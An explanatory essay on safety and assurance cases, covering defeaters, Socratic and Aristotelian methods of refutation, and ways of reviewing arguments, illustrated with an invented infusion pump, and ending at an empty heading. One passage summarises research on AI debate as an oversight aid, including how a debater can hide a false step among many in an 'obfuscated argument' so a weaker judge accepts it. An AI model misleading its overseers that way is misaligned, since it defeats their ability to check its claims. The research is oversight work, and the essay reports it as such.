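# Socratic and dialectical challenge of safety arguments, and Lakatos on refutation

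## Safety arguments and the objections that can defeat them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system such as a nuclear plant, railway, aircraft or medical device is safe enough for a stated use. The stated use is part of the argument because a system that is safe in one setting may be dangerous in another. Engineers make the same kind of argument for security and other properties, and the general term for them all is "assurance case".

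The organisation that makes or runs the system normally writes the safety case. Its most important reader is the regulator or customer who must decide whether the system may go into use. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins write in *Safety Cases* that new defence, nuclear and rail systems in the United Kingdom need a safety case before they can be approved. The operator of a new offshore oil or gas production installation must also submit one before starting operations, according to Oil and Gas UK's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case*. Habli and colleagues trace the practice to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. The emphasis on an explicit written argument came in the 1990s, when researchers at the University of York and the safety consultancy Adelard built on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal logic.

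A regulator could instead give developers a list of the evidence it wants, as some industries do. DO-178C, the guidelines for civil aircraft software, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and fewer for less critical software. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, observed that the list seems to work, since nobody had traced an aircraft accident or serious incident to a flaw in software development. But committees chose the objectives, and there is no good account of why they work, so it is hard to say what should replace them as aircraft become more autonomous. A safety case states the missing reasoning so that a reader can dispute it. Habli and colleagues found very little serious research on whether safety cases make systems safer, and most of what existed relied on interviews, literature reviews and accounts of individual projects.

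### The parts of a case, with an invented example

An infusion pump is a device used to "pump fluids into a patient in a controlled manner" (FDA, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, 2014). The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, recommends that manufacturers include a safety assurance case when they seek clearance for a new or modified pump. One reason, given in its Federal Register notice (2014), is that analyses had shown that manufacturers could correct many design problems while validating and verifying the design.

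The following case is invented. The pump does not exist, and neither do the tests and hospital records that appear below.

- **Top claim:** on general wards, the pump delivers more than 110% of the prescribed dose at most once in 100,000 hours of use.
- **Subclaim A:** the software computes the right flow from the prescription entered.
- **Subclaim B:** a flow sensor stops the motor within 2 seconds of excess flow.
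- **Subclaim C:** a barcode check catches wrong entries.
- **Side claim:** A to C cover every route to an overdose.

The top claim is the conclusion of the whole case. It specifies a place, a quantity and a rate, so a hospital could count overdoses and find it false. "The pump is safe" is too vague to test this way. The top claim covers only overdoses, so a pump that never delivered anything would satisfy it, and a real manufacturer would need a further claim about underdoses.

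The subclaims support the top claim, and each is closer to something an engineer can test. They are worded here as absolutes, but a fuller case would give each one a failure rate and combine those rates to calculate the figure in the top claim.

The side claim is about the argument. A, B and C describe the pump, whereas the side claim asserts that the step from A, B and C to the top claim is legitimate. Its importance is easiest to see by leaving it out. Write T for the top claim, S for the side claim and ∧ for "and". Without the side claim, the case amounts to

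A ∧ B ∧ C *suggests* T,

because some other route to an overdose might exist. With it, the case becomes

S ∧ A ∧ B ∧ C *implies* T.

Rushby recommends this repair for any argument that works through a list of hazards (the things that could go wrong with a system). Critics had objected that such an argument can never be conclusive, because nobody can know that the list is complete. Rushby responds by stating the list's completeness as a separate claim. The uncertainty remains, but it is now tied to a specific claim, and a reviewer knows to ask which method of hazard analysis the engineers used, how diligently they applied it, and how well it has worked in the past.

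Every branch of the argument must end somewhere, usually in evidence such as test results, design reviews or mathematical analyses. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, distinguish what a piece of evidence is from what it means. Suppose a laboratory reports that the sensor stopped the motor within 2 seconds in all 500 bench trials. Subclaim B is about the sensor in use on wards, so inferring it from this measurement needs separate support, for example a reason to think that the bench trials resemble ward conditions. Bloomfield and colleagues also advise asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. If a good sensor would pass all 500 trials 99% of the time and a defective one 90% of the time, a pass does little to tell the two apart.

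The last part is the written justification, a short text at each step explaining why the subclaims or evidence beneath it are sufficient for the claim above. For the main step of the pump case, this text would describe the hazard analysis and explain why it led to only three subclaims.

Engineers often draw a safety argument as a diagram. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), a notation from Adelard, links each claim through an argument node to the subclaims or evidence that support it. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, uses rectangles for claims, parallelograms for the strategies for supporting them, and circles for evidence.

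### Validity and soundness

A safety case can go wrong in its form or in its content. Bloomfield and colleagues call a case valid when its claims fit together, meaning that a further step supports every subclaim and side claim until each branch ends in evidence, a stated assumption or a risk that somebody has explicitly accepted. They call it sound when it is valid and people also judge its premises and written justifications to be good.

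Validity does not depend on what the claims mean, so it is easy to satisfy and a computer program can check it. If the only evidence for subclaim C is the barcode supplier's sales brochure, the pump case is still valid because it has evidence wherever evidence is required, but no competent reviewer would call it sound. Conversely, if the barcode check works perfectly but the manufacturer has attached no evidence to subclaim C, the claim is true and the case is incomplete.

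People who understand the system must judge whether the argument is sound, and they must examine each step separately. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) set the standard at indefeasibility, meaning that no credible new information would change the judgement. They also want each step's subclaims and side claim to entail the claim above, with any exception flagged for special care. Real cases are far too large to hold in mind at once, but reviewers can check them one step at a time if each step is conclusive on its own.

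### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater is an objection that, if true, removes or weakens the support for part of a safety case. Engineers took the term from epistemology, the study of knowledge, and it has an older history in law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed to conditions that can defeat the claim that a contract exists, even when the standard definition is met.

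The philosopher John Pollock developed the idea into a general theory. In an example from his *Defeasible Reasoning*, someone observes a number of swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white. Later, in Australia, the same person sees a black one. They must give up the conclusion but can keep the premises, since the swans they observed earlier really were white. With a deductive argument, anyone who gives up the conclusion must also give up a premise.

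The black swan is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the conclusion false. Pollock distinguished it from an undercutting defeater, which attacks the inference. In one example, Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that not all swans are white, and a reliable acquaintance then says that Herbert is incompetent. This removes the reason to believe Herbert's report but gives no reason to believe that all swans are white, since Herbert may have been right by accident.

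Later writers added undermining defeaters, which attack an argument's premises. Prakken's *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments* derives all three kinds from the parts of an argument that can be attacked, with rebutting defeaters attacking its conclusion and undercutting defeaters its inferences. Pollock needed only these two because most premises are conclusions of earlier reasoning, so an objector can rebut those conclusions or undercut the reasoning behind them. The third kind is convenient for safety cases, which depend heavily on test reports and other documents that a reviewer may have reason to distrust.

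In the pump case, a **rebutting defeater** might come from hospital records. Suppose they show six deliveries above 110% of the prescribed dose in 200,000 hours of use on general wards. At the rate stated in the top claim, we would expect at most two. If overdoses occur independently, six or more would occur by chance in only about one such sample in sixty. The records are therefore a reason to think the top claim is false, though not a proof.

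An **undercutting defeater** is a reason to think that a step does not follow. Suppose the pump should deliver a dose in ten seconds, but the motor runs correctly for eight seconds and then doubles its speed. The sensor stops it two seconds later, as subclaim B requires, but by then the patient has received 120% of the dose. The prescription was right and the software computed the right flow, so A, B and C can all be true while the patient gets an overdose.

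For an **undermining defeater**, suppose the 500 bench trials used an earlier model of the flow sensor. The report may be accurate about that model, and the new sensor may be just as fast. But the report is no longer good evidence for subclaim B, which is unsupported until somebody tests the current sensor.

The difference between distrusting evidence and distrusting what someone infers from it can be slight. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein illustrate it in *Eliminative Induction* with an argument about the keypad of a medical device. The argument uses logs that show no user errors as evidence that the key markings are unambiguous. Inaccuracies in the logs would undermine the evidence. Even accurate logs might cover too few trials, or only untypical users, which would undercut the inference. The remedies differ, because better record-keeping would not fix a poor choice of users.

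Rushby does not find the classification useful, and the pump case suggests one reason for scepticism. The ten-second dose undercuts the step to the top claim, but it can equally be said to rebut the side claim that A to C cover every route to an overdose. If the manufacturer had left out the side claim, the objection could only have been undercutting. The label therefore depends partly on how the author has laid out the case. The three kinds do still serve as a reminder of where to look. Goodenough and colleagues use them this way, looking for counterexamples to each claim, reasons why each piece of evidence might not be valid, and conditions under which each inference would fail.

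A deeper disagreement lies behind this one. Goodenough and colleagues hold that arguments about system properties are in practice always open to revision, and that confidence grows as engineers eliminate reasons for doubt. Rushby accepts openness during development and review but wants the reasoning steps of a finished case to be conclusive. In his view, an engineer who calls a step merely suggestive is admitting to an unknown defeater and cannot say how much it matters. Leaving out anything the engineer did know about the gap would be irresponsible. Rushby concedes that certainty is still out of reach, but he confines the remaining uncertainty to the evidence, including the evidence that the list of hazards is complete, because engineers have some means of weighing it there.

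A successful objection to a safety case does not necessarily mean that the system is dangerous. Of the three objections to the pump, the hospital records indicate overdoses on the wards and the ten-second dose is a way one could happen, but the outdated sensor report shows only that nobody has tested the right part. That is still a serious defect in the safety case because, as Rushby explains, test evidence is meant to justify confidence in a claim, and weak evidence fails to do so even if there was no fault to find.

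Rushby compares a defeater in an argument to a hazard in a system. The two can coincide, as when a reviewer looking for a gap in the reasoning finds a way the pump could harm someone. Many objections begin as a vague feeling that a step is not quite right. Bloomfield and colleagues call an uninvestigated objection a doubt, and they keep it attached to the case until someone dismisses it or develops it into a specific defeater with its own argument. They recommend that developers deliberately raise doubts about their own work to guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support and overlook contrary evidence.

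They describe this exchange of objection and reply as an application of the Socratic method, in which a questioner exposes error by examining another person's beliefs. They also compare the role of defeaters to that of falsification in science, where researchers test a theory against observations that could show it to be false. For this comparison they cite *Proofs and Refutations*, in which the philosopher Imre Lakatos examined how mathematicians revise a conjecture and its proof when somebody produces a counterexample.

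## Questioning a claim until it conflicts with what its author accepts

In Plato's early dialogues, Socrates questions people with a reputation for wisdom and refutes them using claims they already accept. Scholars call this method the elenchus, a Greek word that the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates (469–399 BC)* (1998) translates as "putting to the test" or "refutation". The method suits a safety reviewer, who usually knows the system less well than the people who built it, because those people can supply the premises.

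Modern debate about the elenchus starts from a 1983 article by the scholar Gregory Vlastos. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare set out his account in four steps:

1. The answerer asserts a thesis, *p*, which Socrates thinks false.
2. Socrates secures agreement to further premises, *q* and *r*, usually without arguing for them.
3. Socrates argues, and the answerer agrees, that *q* and *r* entail not-*p*.
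4. Socrates declares that *p* is false.

According to *Socratic philosophizing* (2020), a survey of the debate, Vlastos also required the answerer to be sincere. The answerer must assert *p* as their own belief, and Socrates must derive not-*p* from other things they believe.

### Two refutations in Plato's *Laches*

In the *Laches*, two fathers ask the generals Laches and Nicias whether their sons should learn to fight in armour. Socrates instead asks Laches what courage is. Laches says that a courageous man stays at his post and fights. Socrates replies that Scythian horsemen fight while retreating, and that the Spartans at Plataea fell back before they turned and won. He asks what all forms of courage have in common.

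Laches then proposes that courage is a kind of endurance of the soul. The refutation fits Vlastos's steps:

- ***p*:** courage is endurance.
- ***q*:** courage is noble.
- ***r*:** foolish endurance is harmful and not noble.

In Plato's *Laches*, Laches claims that courage is endurance. Under Socrates' questioning, he also accepts that courage is noble and that foolish endurance is not. But if courage is endurance, then foolish endurance is courage and therefore noble, which contradicts what he has accepted. Laches then agrees that only wise endurance is courage.

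Socrates asks what the endurance has to be wise about. Someone who keeps spending money because he knows it will bring him more is enduring wisely, but Laches will not call him courageous. Socrates next describes a soldier who holds his ground knowing that help is coming and that the enemy is weaker. Laches thinks a man in the opposing army who holds out against him is braver. He also thinks that someone who dives into a well without knowing how to dive is braver than a skilled diver. This gives a second refutation:

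- ***p*:** only wise endurance is courage.
- ***q*:** the unskilled diver is braver than the skilled one.
- ***r*:** the unskilled diver's endurance is foolish.

Together, *p* and *r* imply that the unskilled diver has no courage, so he cannot be the braver of the two. Laches admits that they have gone wrong somewhere. He is annoyed because he still thinks he knows what courage is but cannot put it into words. Nicias offers his own definition, Socrates refutes that too, and the conversation ends without an answer.

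### Which statement to give up

Laches could have kept *p* and denied *q*, saying that someone who dives without knowing how is merely reckless. Nicias takes this position later in the same conversation, when he says that many of the actions other people call courageous are rash.

Vlastos called this the problem of the elenchus. The first three steps establish that *p*, *q* and *r* cannot all be true, but not which one is false, because nobody has given a reason for *q* or *r*. The fourth step therefore needs further support.

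Vlastos thought that Socrates found the support in two assumptions, both drawn from long experience of such conversations:

- **A:** anyone who has a false moral belief also has true beliefs that entail its negation.
- **B:** Socrates's own moral beliefs are consistent.

Suppose Socrates held a false moral belief. By A he would also hold true beliefs that contradict it, so his beliefs would be inconsistent. If B rules that out, all his moral beliefs are true. Socrates also accepts *q* and *r*, so they are true and *p* is false. The answerer could not save *p* by giving up *q*, because by A Socrates could find other beliefs of theirs that contradict *p*.

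Richard Kraut replied that it would be arrogant of Socrates to believe A, since he had only a finite number of arguments and could not count on always finding another. Kraut also doubted that there was a problem to solve, because every argument starts from premises it does not prove, and Socrates chooses ones that seem compelling. Vlastos then conceded that only one dialogue, the *Gorgias*, contains evidence that Socrates believed A.

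Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith pointed out that experience could not have taught Socrates A in any case. His conversations had exposed inconsistencies between beliefs, but an inconsistency does not show which belief is true. Consistent beliefs can also be false. In their example, someone could consistently believe that Socrates is married to Xanthippe and that Socrates can fly. Brickhouse and Smith later argued that Socrates could gain confidence in a belief by testing it repeatedly on many people. Later still, they concluded that the problem was not special to Socrates, since anyone who makes an argument has to say what supports its premises.

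Benson (2009), in *Socratic Method*, denies that the elenchus refutes *p*. In his reading, Socrates requires only that the answerer believe the premises, *q* and *r*, and be aware of believing them. He requires the same of *p*, so he has no grounds for treating *q* and *r* as more credible. Socrates can instead conclude that the answerer lacks the knowledge they claim, because someone who knew the subject would have consistent beliefs about it. Benson counts 21 people in these dialogues whose claim to wisdom Socrates examines. None proves to be wise, and only seven come to recognise their ignorance.

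Benson's conclusion gives a reviewer enough reason to stop trusting an author's word about a system. A regulator also needs to know which statement is false, and Benson says this requires premises that are better known or better justified than *p*. People discussing a pump can often inspect it, whereas people discussing courage have little to appeal to beyond their own opinions and examples.

### Aristotle's rules for the two sides

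Aristotle wrote down rules for this kind of argument. In the debates he describes, one person lays down a thesis and answers questions, and the other tries to derive a conclusion from premises the answerer has granted. *Topics* distinguishes between adopting a wrong position and defending a position badly. Reviewers need this distinction because a safety case's author may give poor answers in support of a true claim.

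The premises should be accepted opinions, such as those of most people or of experts. Aristotle also wants them to be more generally accepted than the conclusion, and he advises the answerer to refuse any that are not. This requirement is weaker than Benson's. If nearly everyone believes *p*, then nearly everyone rejects the conclusion, not-*p*, and the questioner may use unpopular premises as long as people reject them less strongly. The premises may then be less credible than *p*. A safety reviewer should therefore compare the premises with *p* itself, including the evidence for each, since a whole industry can accept something false.

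Aristotle, in *On Sophistical Refutations*, lists thirteen ways in which an argument can look like a refutation without being one. Six depend on language, such as a word with two meanings, and seven do not. He thinks all thirteen come from ignoring what a refutation is, so his definition can be used to test an apparent refutation. The conclusion must follow necessarily from what the answerer has granted, and the questioner must not have assumed the point at issue. The conclusion must also contradict the thesis itself, in the same respect, relation, manner and time. For example, "two is double one" and "two is not double three" do not contradict each other, because they compare two with different numbers.

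The second refutation of Laches arguably fails this test. Laches grants that an unskilled diver is more foolish than a skilled one, and Socrates then treats the unskilled diver's endurance as simply foolish. But someone who cannot dive and jumps into a well to save a child may have judged correctly that the risk was worth taking.

A reviewer could easily make the same mistake with the invented infusion pump from the previous section, by saying that the overdose during the ten-second dose refutes subclaim B, which concerns the flow sensor. The sensor stopped the motor within 2 seconds, as B requires, so the overdose does not refute B.

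Another fault on Aristotle's list is asking two questions as if they were one. "Have you tested the motor and the sensor software?" invites a single yes from an author who has tested only one of them properly.

### A procedure for a reviewer

A reviewer can combine these rules as follows:

1. Write the claim down and agree with its author what would make it false.
2. Ask about the facts on which the claim depends, one question at a time, and record the evidence for each answer.
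3. If the answers seem to conflict with the claim, write out the argument and check that the contradiction really follows.
4. List the ways to restore consistency, including those that save the claim.
5. Compare the evidence and give up the statement with the weakest support.
6. Question the revised claim in the same way.

Suppose the pump case's author says, "The sensor rules out an overdose from a runaway motor." The reviewer asks what "rules out" means. The author settles on a more exact claim, *p*, which is subclaim B applied to runaways: the sensor stops a runaway motor within 2 seconds, whatever made it run away.

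The reviewer then asks what connects the sensor to the motor. The author grants *q*, that the same software drives both and that the sensor can stop the motor only through that software. The reviewer asks what could make the motor run away, and the author grants *r*, that a software fault could.

*q* and *r* do not yet entail not-*p*, because a fault might speed up the motor but leave the part of the program that responds to the sensor working normally. So the reviewer asks whether one fault could both speed up the motor and prevent the response. The author agrees that if the program froze with the motor running fast, nothing would respond to the sensor. The reviewer rewrites *r* to say that a software fault can start a runaway and also prevent any response to the sensor. Now the three statements cannot all be true, and the author can resolve the conflict in three ways. The pump and the evidence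 in the last column are invented.

| Statement given up | What the author would then say | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | The sensor stops runaways that have other causes, such as an electrical fault. | The sensor passed 500 bench trials, all with the software working normally. |
| *q* | The sensor can cut the motor's power without the software. | The circuit diagram shows no such connection, and an inspection of the pump confirms this. |
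| *r* | No software fault can do both things at once. | A test log records that the program once froze with the motor running fast, and that the motor did not stop. |

The evidence favours giving up *p*. The 500 bench trials do not strongly support it, because the sensor would have passed them whether or not a frozen program could disable it. The inspection and the test log directly support *q* and *r*. The reviewer started with a doubt about shared software and now has a specific defeater for subclaim B.

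The choice is not always this easy. Bloomfield and colleagues write that deciding which parts of a contested case to adjust "cannot be reduced to calculation". If nobody had inspected the pump and the circuit diagram were two years old, *q* would be much less secure, and it would be sensible to open up a current pump before giving up any claim.

The author can also change the pump. Bloomfield and colleagues mention adding a monitor that detects a dangerous condition while the system is running and masks it. A separate circuit that measured the flow and cut the motor's power would make *q* false of the new design. The author could then assert *p* again, supported by new tests, and the reviewer could ask new questions, such as whether the circuit and the software share a power supply.

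### How the questioning can go wrong

If the reviewer had let "rules out" pass, the author could have said at the end that they only meant "makes unlikely". Aristotle tells answerers to say "I do not understand" when a question is unclear, and to separate its possible meanings before they answer. If they wait until later, nobody can tell whether they had noticed the ambiguity when they answered. Sometimes there is no definite meaning to recover. Benson thinks Laches's beliefs about courage were confused and indefinite, rather than clear but conflicting. When a safety claim is this indefinite, its author has to decide what it means before anyone can refute it.

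People also concede things because they are tired. In another dialogue, the *Charmides*, a young man's third attempt to define temperance is a definition he has heard from others and may not understand, which Benson describes as grasping at straws. An engineer in the third hour of a review can easily do the same. Aristotle recommends tactics that exploit an answerer's inattention, such as asking for the most important concession last and padding the argument with irrelevant detail. These tactics belong to competitive debate, and a reviewer should instead explain why each question matters and give the author time to check the answers against documents.

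The author has duties too. Aristotle calls anyone who hinders the shared task a bad partner, whether an answerer who refuses to grant the obvious or a questioner who picks fights. In the pump example, the reviewer did not need the author's goodwill or stamina, because the inspection and the test log would have counted against *p* whatever the author conceded.

A refutation may leave nothing in place of the claim it removes. At the end of the *Laches*, nobody has defined courage, and Socrates agrees to come back the next morning. A regulator deciding whether hospitals can use the pump may not be able to wait. Giving up *p* removes part of the top claim's support, but the regulator still does not know how often the software freezes or how many overdoses to expect. The reviewer should therefore record what would restore the support, for example a separate cut-off circuit or a measured rate of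 freezes. In Lakatos's classroom dialogue, *Proofs and Refutations*, the teacher and pupils also use objections constructively.

The hardest errors to find are false beliefs that the author and the reviewer share. Suppose both assume that the drug can flow only when the motor turns. If the bag hangs above the patient and a clamp fails, gravity can empty it through the tube with the motor switched off. Stopping the motor would not stop the flow, however quickly the sensor responded. But the assumption conflicts with nothing else they believe, so they could question each other at length without noticing the error. A nurse who had seen a bag empty this way could quickly correct them.

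## Who should look for objections, and how

Engineers who set out to show that a pump is safe will tend to notice evidence that it is. Critics of safety cases say that the method encourages this confirmation bias by starting from the desired conclusion. The best-known critic is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) reports her further objections that companies often write the case after finishing the design, too late to influence the product, and that some treat it as paperwork. Writing the case late makes the bias worse, because the company is then under pressure to show that its finished product is safe. An official review made similar criticisms of the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, after an accident in 2006.

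Some people who write safety cases doubt the charge of confirmation bias. White (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, accepts that authors intend from the start to argue that the system is safe, since they would hardly begin otherwise, but asks whether that intention is a bias. It need not be, because a scientist can expect a theory to pass a test and still run the test fairly. The intention becomes a bias if it changes what the authors look for or how they interpret what they find.

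There is little direct evidence on whether writing a safety argument leads to confirmation bias. Hobbs ran an experiment on whether the notation engineers use influences the structure of a safety argument (*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, 2015). Hobbs later cited it in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (2019) as some evidence that Goal Structuring Notation leads to confirmation bias.

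Habli and colleagues call the criticism credible, although they reject the claim that companies only write safety cases at the end of development. Evidence that safety cases work is scarce, but they point out that this is also true of most other safety activities. They therefore want researchers to compare safety cases with the alternatives and find out where each works best. They also think it very unlikely that safety cases have no effect, because the money spent on them probably comes out of other safety work. An error-free safety case could still make a pump less safe if the engineers who wrote it would otherwise have spent the time testing.

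One alternative is for regulators to prescribe what developers must do. In a mailing-list discussion headed *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) worried that the field was moving towards setting goals without the engineering techniques to tell whether anyone had met them. Leveson did not expect better review to make up for inadequate methods of analysis. In another message, Leveson argued that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias. A required process does prevent some kinds of bias. For example, an engineer who must run 500 trials cannot stop after 50 good ones. But bias can still affect how people interpret the results and check that staff followed the process.

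Hawkins replies to the critics by making challenge part of writing the safety case. The writer of the case proposes one level of the argument, such as the claim that a pump is safe because its designers have dealt with each listed hazard. Before adding the next level, the writer looks for reasons it might be wrong, now or later in the system's life, and deals with any they find. An independent review follows once the case is ready. Hawkins illustrates the method with an insulin pump but does not test whether it reduces bias.

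### Authors, colleagues and outsiders

A safety argument's author is the easiest person to recruit as a challenger and usually the best informed. BlackBerry QNX, a software company, prepared six safety cases for its operating system between 2010 and 2016, and they satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, the company asked its own engineers to think of ways in which the system might be unsafe or the evidence inadequate, and then tried to eliminate each one. Hobbs reports that this uncovered more than 20 problems that the company had missed in the earlier cases. Some needed changes that took time, and the company sent the certification body 13 formal requests with plans for making those changes.

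One of the problems concerned a rule that programmers who changed the code had to publish the results of an automated check when they sent the change for review. In earlier years, the safety team had asked programmers whether they followed this rule. They said yes, and an audit of randomly chosen reviews supported their answer. In 2018 the team asked whether anyone could think of a time when they had not followed it. Some programmers then said that when a reviewer sent code back for changes, people did not always publish new results with the revised version. They had worried about this for some time, but it had never seemed serious enough to report.

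This is a company's account of its own work, with no comparison group. The engineers had also examined the product six times before, and a seventh look might have found something whatever questions they asked. The example of the automated check is still persuasive, because the programmers already knew about the problem and the new question prompted them to mention it.

Authors cannot raise objections that depend on facts they do not know. An outsider may know those facts, as did the nurse who had seen gravity empty a drug bag. Outsiders also have less reason to defend the design. But they know less about the system and may have to learn about it from a very long document. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to find the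 argument in so much material may end up commenting on the presentation rather than the argument.

A project could also appoint a colleague as devil's advocate, to argue against the case whatever they privately think. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, had groups discuss a problem with either a sincere dissenter or one of three versions of a devil's advocate. People who had heard the sincere dissenter proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, than people who had heard any of the devil's advocates. In a related experiment, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate tended to make people think of more arguments for the view they already held. Perhaps people discount an objection when they know the speaker is playing a part.

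These were short discussions among people with no system to build, so they are only a rough guide to a safety review. Still, they suggest finding out who already has doubts before assigning anyone to invent objections. The QNX programmers, for example, had sincere doubts, but nobody had asked them the right question.

Critics can also offer a rival proposal. In dialectical inquiry, one side makes a recommendation, the other makes a different one from opposing assumptions, and the group debates both. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared this with devil's advocacy and with ordinary consensus in groups making decisions about business strategy. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both produced better recommendations than consensus, and dialectical inquiry was the better of the two at bringing out the assumptions behind a recommendation. The consensus groups were more satisfied with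 their decisions and keener to go on working together, which may be one reason organisations avoid the other two methods. The closest equivalent in safety work is a counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case is inadequate.

### Groups, imagined failures and debates between AI systems

Discussion can help people look for evidence against a claim even if nobody has an assigned role. The Wason selection task is a logic puzzle that requires looking for such evidence. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number. People choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. Many choose the vowel and the even number, but the right choice is the vowel and the odd number, because only a card with a vowel and an odd number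 could break the rule.

Moshman and Geil (1998), in *Collaborative Reasoning*, gave a puzzle of this kind to 32 students working alone and to 20 groups of five or six. Only 9% of the individuals solved it, compared with 75% of the groups. If each member had a 9% chance of finding the answer alone, about 40% of groups would contain at least one person who had found it. Discussion therefore seems to have done more than spread a solution that somebody already had. However, people can verify the puzzle's answer once they hear it, whereas engineers may go on disagreeing about whether a bench trial resembles a hospital ward.

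Another technique is the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), in *Back to the Future*, found that people gave more reasons for an event when told to treat it as certain. Imagining it in the past rather than the future made little difference. A team reviewing the pump should therefore start from "the pump has given a patient a fatal overdose" and explain how it happened, rather than asking whether it could. The additional explanations are not necessarily better, and someone still has to investigate them.

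Researchers have also had AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge who knows less than they do. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. For language-model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reports that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between two AI systems than after advice from one.

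In the story experiment, a debater could settle many points by quoting a line of the story. Debates about long arguments are harder, because of a problem that Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 and called obfuscated arguments. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and a false conclusion. At least one step must be wrong, but the honest debater may be unable to tell which. If the judge asks about any one step, the honest debater can only say that it is probably fine. A judge who asks about every step may therefore accept the conclusion.

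Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other assigns a probability to each, so the second system can express doubt without locating the error. They proved that honest debaters can succeed under certain assumptions, including that the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. The proof does not show that a safety case would meet these assumptions.

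Reviewers of a long safety case face the same difficulty, and they can sometimes avoid it by testing the top claim directly. In the pump case, the hospital's overdose records counted against that claim before anyone knew which step in the argument had failed.

### Searching the argument one step at a time

A simple way to search is to check each part of the case for all three kinds of defeater, asking whether the claim could be false, whether the evidence could be wrong, and whether the claim could fail to follow even if the evidence is right. For example, subclaim C of the pump case is that a barcode check catches wrong entries. It would be false if nurses typed in the dose by hand whenever a label would not scan. A log of successful scans would be unreliable evidence if the scanner did not record its failures. Even an accurate log would show only that the scanner reads labels correctly,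 and a pharmacist might have put the wrong label on the bag.

QNX's experience suggests asking for examples rather than confirmation. "Has a wrong entry ever got past the check?" is more likely to produce an objection than "Does the check work?"

This takes a long time on a real case. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) uses a case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, from damage. The case has 506 parts, so one pass at ten minutes each would take 84 hours, or about two working weeks. Hawkins recommends challenging each level as the author writes it, which spreads out the work and makes objections easier to act on. A reviewer with less time could start with the parts whose failure would do the most harm.

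Lists of common mistakes also help, because they prompt questions that a reviewer might not think of. Greenwell and colleagues published a list of fallacies in safety arguments in 2006, and *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) reproduces it with examples about small drones. The list has 18 entries in three groups: reasons that are irrelevant, reasons that nobody should accept as they stand, and reasons too weak to support the conclusion. An example from the first group is choosing a battery because it looks the newest, when its appearance doesn't show its condition. An example from the second is the circular claim that "the battery won't fail if the battery works correctly". An example from the third is concluding from two one-minute flights that a battery will last for eight minutes.

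Recognizing a fallacy by name can prompt a reviewer to compare the evidence with the claim, but only the comparison shows how weak the argument is. Gohar and colleagues illustrate the gambler's fallacy with the claim that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights had no problems. Those flights are evidence of safety, though not a guarantee. If flights are independent and equally risky, 100 without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. That could be enough for a drone over an empty field, but it is far too weak to support a claim of one failure in 100,000 flights.

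Gohar and colleagues put these fallacies into a wider classification of defeaters. They searched 20 years of publications for safety arguments with recorded objections and added arguments from their own work on drones. Two of them independently sorted the objections, and the team settled on seven categories. This table illustrates each category with objections to an invented pump.

| Category | Possible objection to the pump case |
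|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The pump passed its tests as a whole, but this does not prove that every part works. |
| Context of use | A nurse enters the dose in the wrong unit. |
| Validity of evidence | The bench trials used water, and the drug is thicker. |
| Requirements | Nobody specified what the pump should do if a label will not scan. |
| Structure of the system | The motor and the sensor depend on the same software. |
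| Deliberate attack | An intruder changes the dose through the hospital network. |
| Uncertainty | Nobody knows how often the program freezes. |

Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. The shared software, for example, is a weakness in the system's structure and also undercuts the evidence from trials in which the software worked normally, so a reviewer can file it under either heading. More importantly, the classification comes from only six safety arguments, in ten papers, so a reviewer who has considered all seven categories may still have missed a kind of objection that none of those arguments contained. Gohar and colleagues also warn that working from fixed categories could make people less creative. Reviewers could reduce this risk by writing down their own objections before they look at the list.

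Several of these objections are ordinary hazards that the pump's engineers should have found in their hazard analysis. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) noticed the same thing in published lists of defeaters, some of which include failures such as a loss of power. They ask whether searching for defeaters is meant to supplement safety analysis or replace it, and how much it adds for its cost. If a review of the pump turned up a dozen unlisted hazards, it would be sensible to repeat the hazard analysis as well as address those dozen, because the method that missed them had probably missed others.

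### Filling in a Defeater Card

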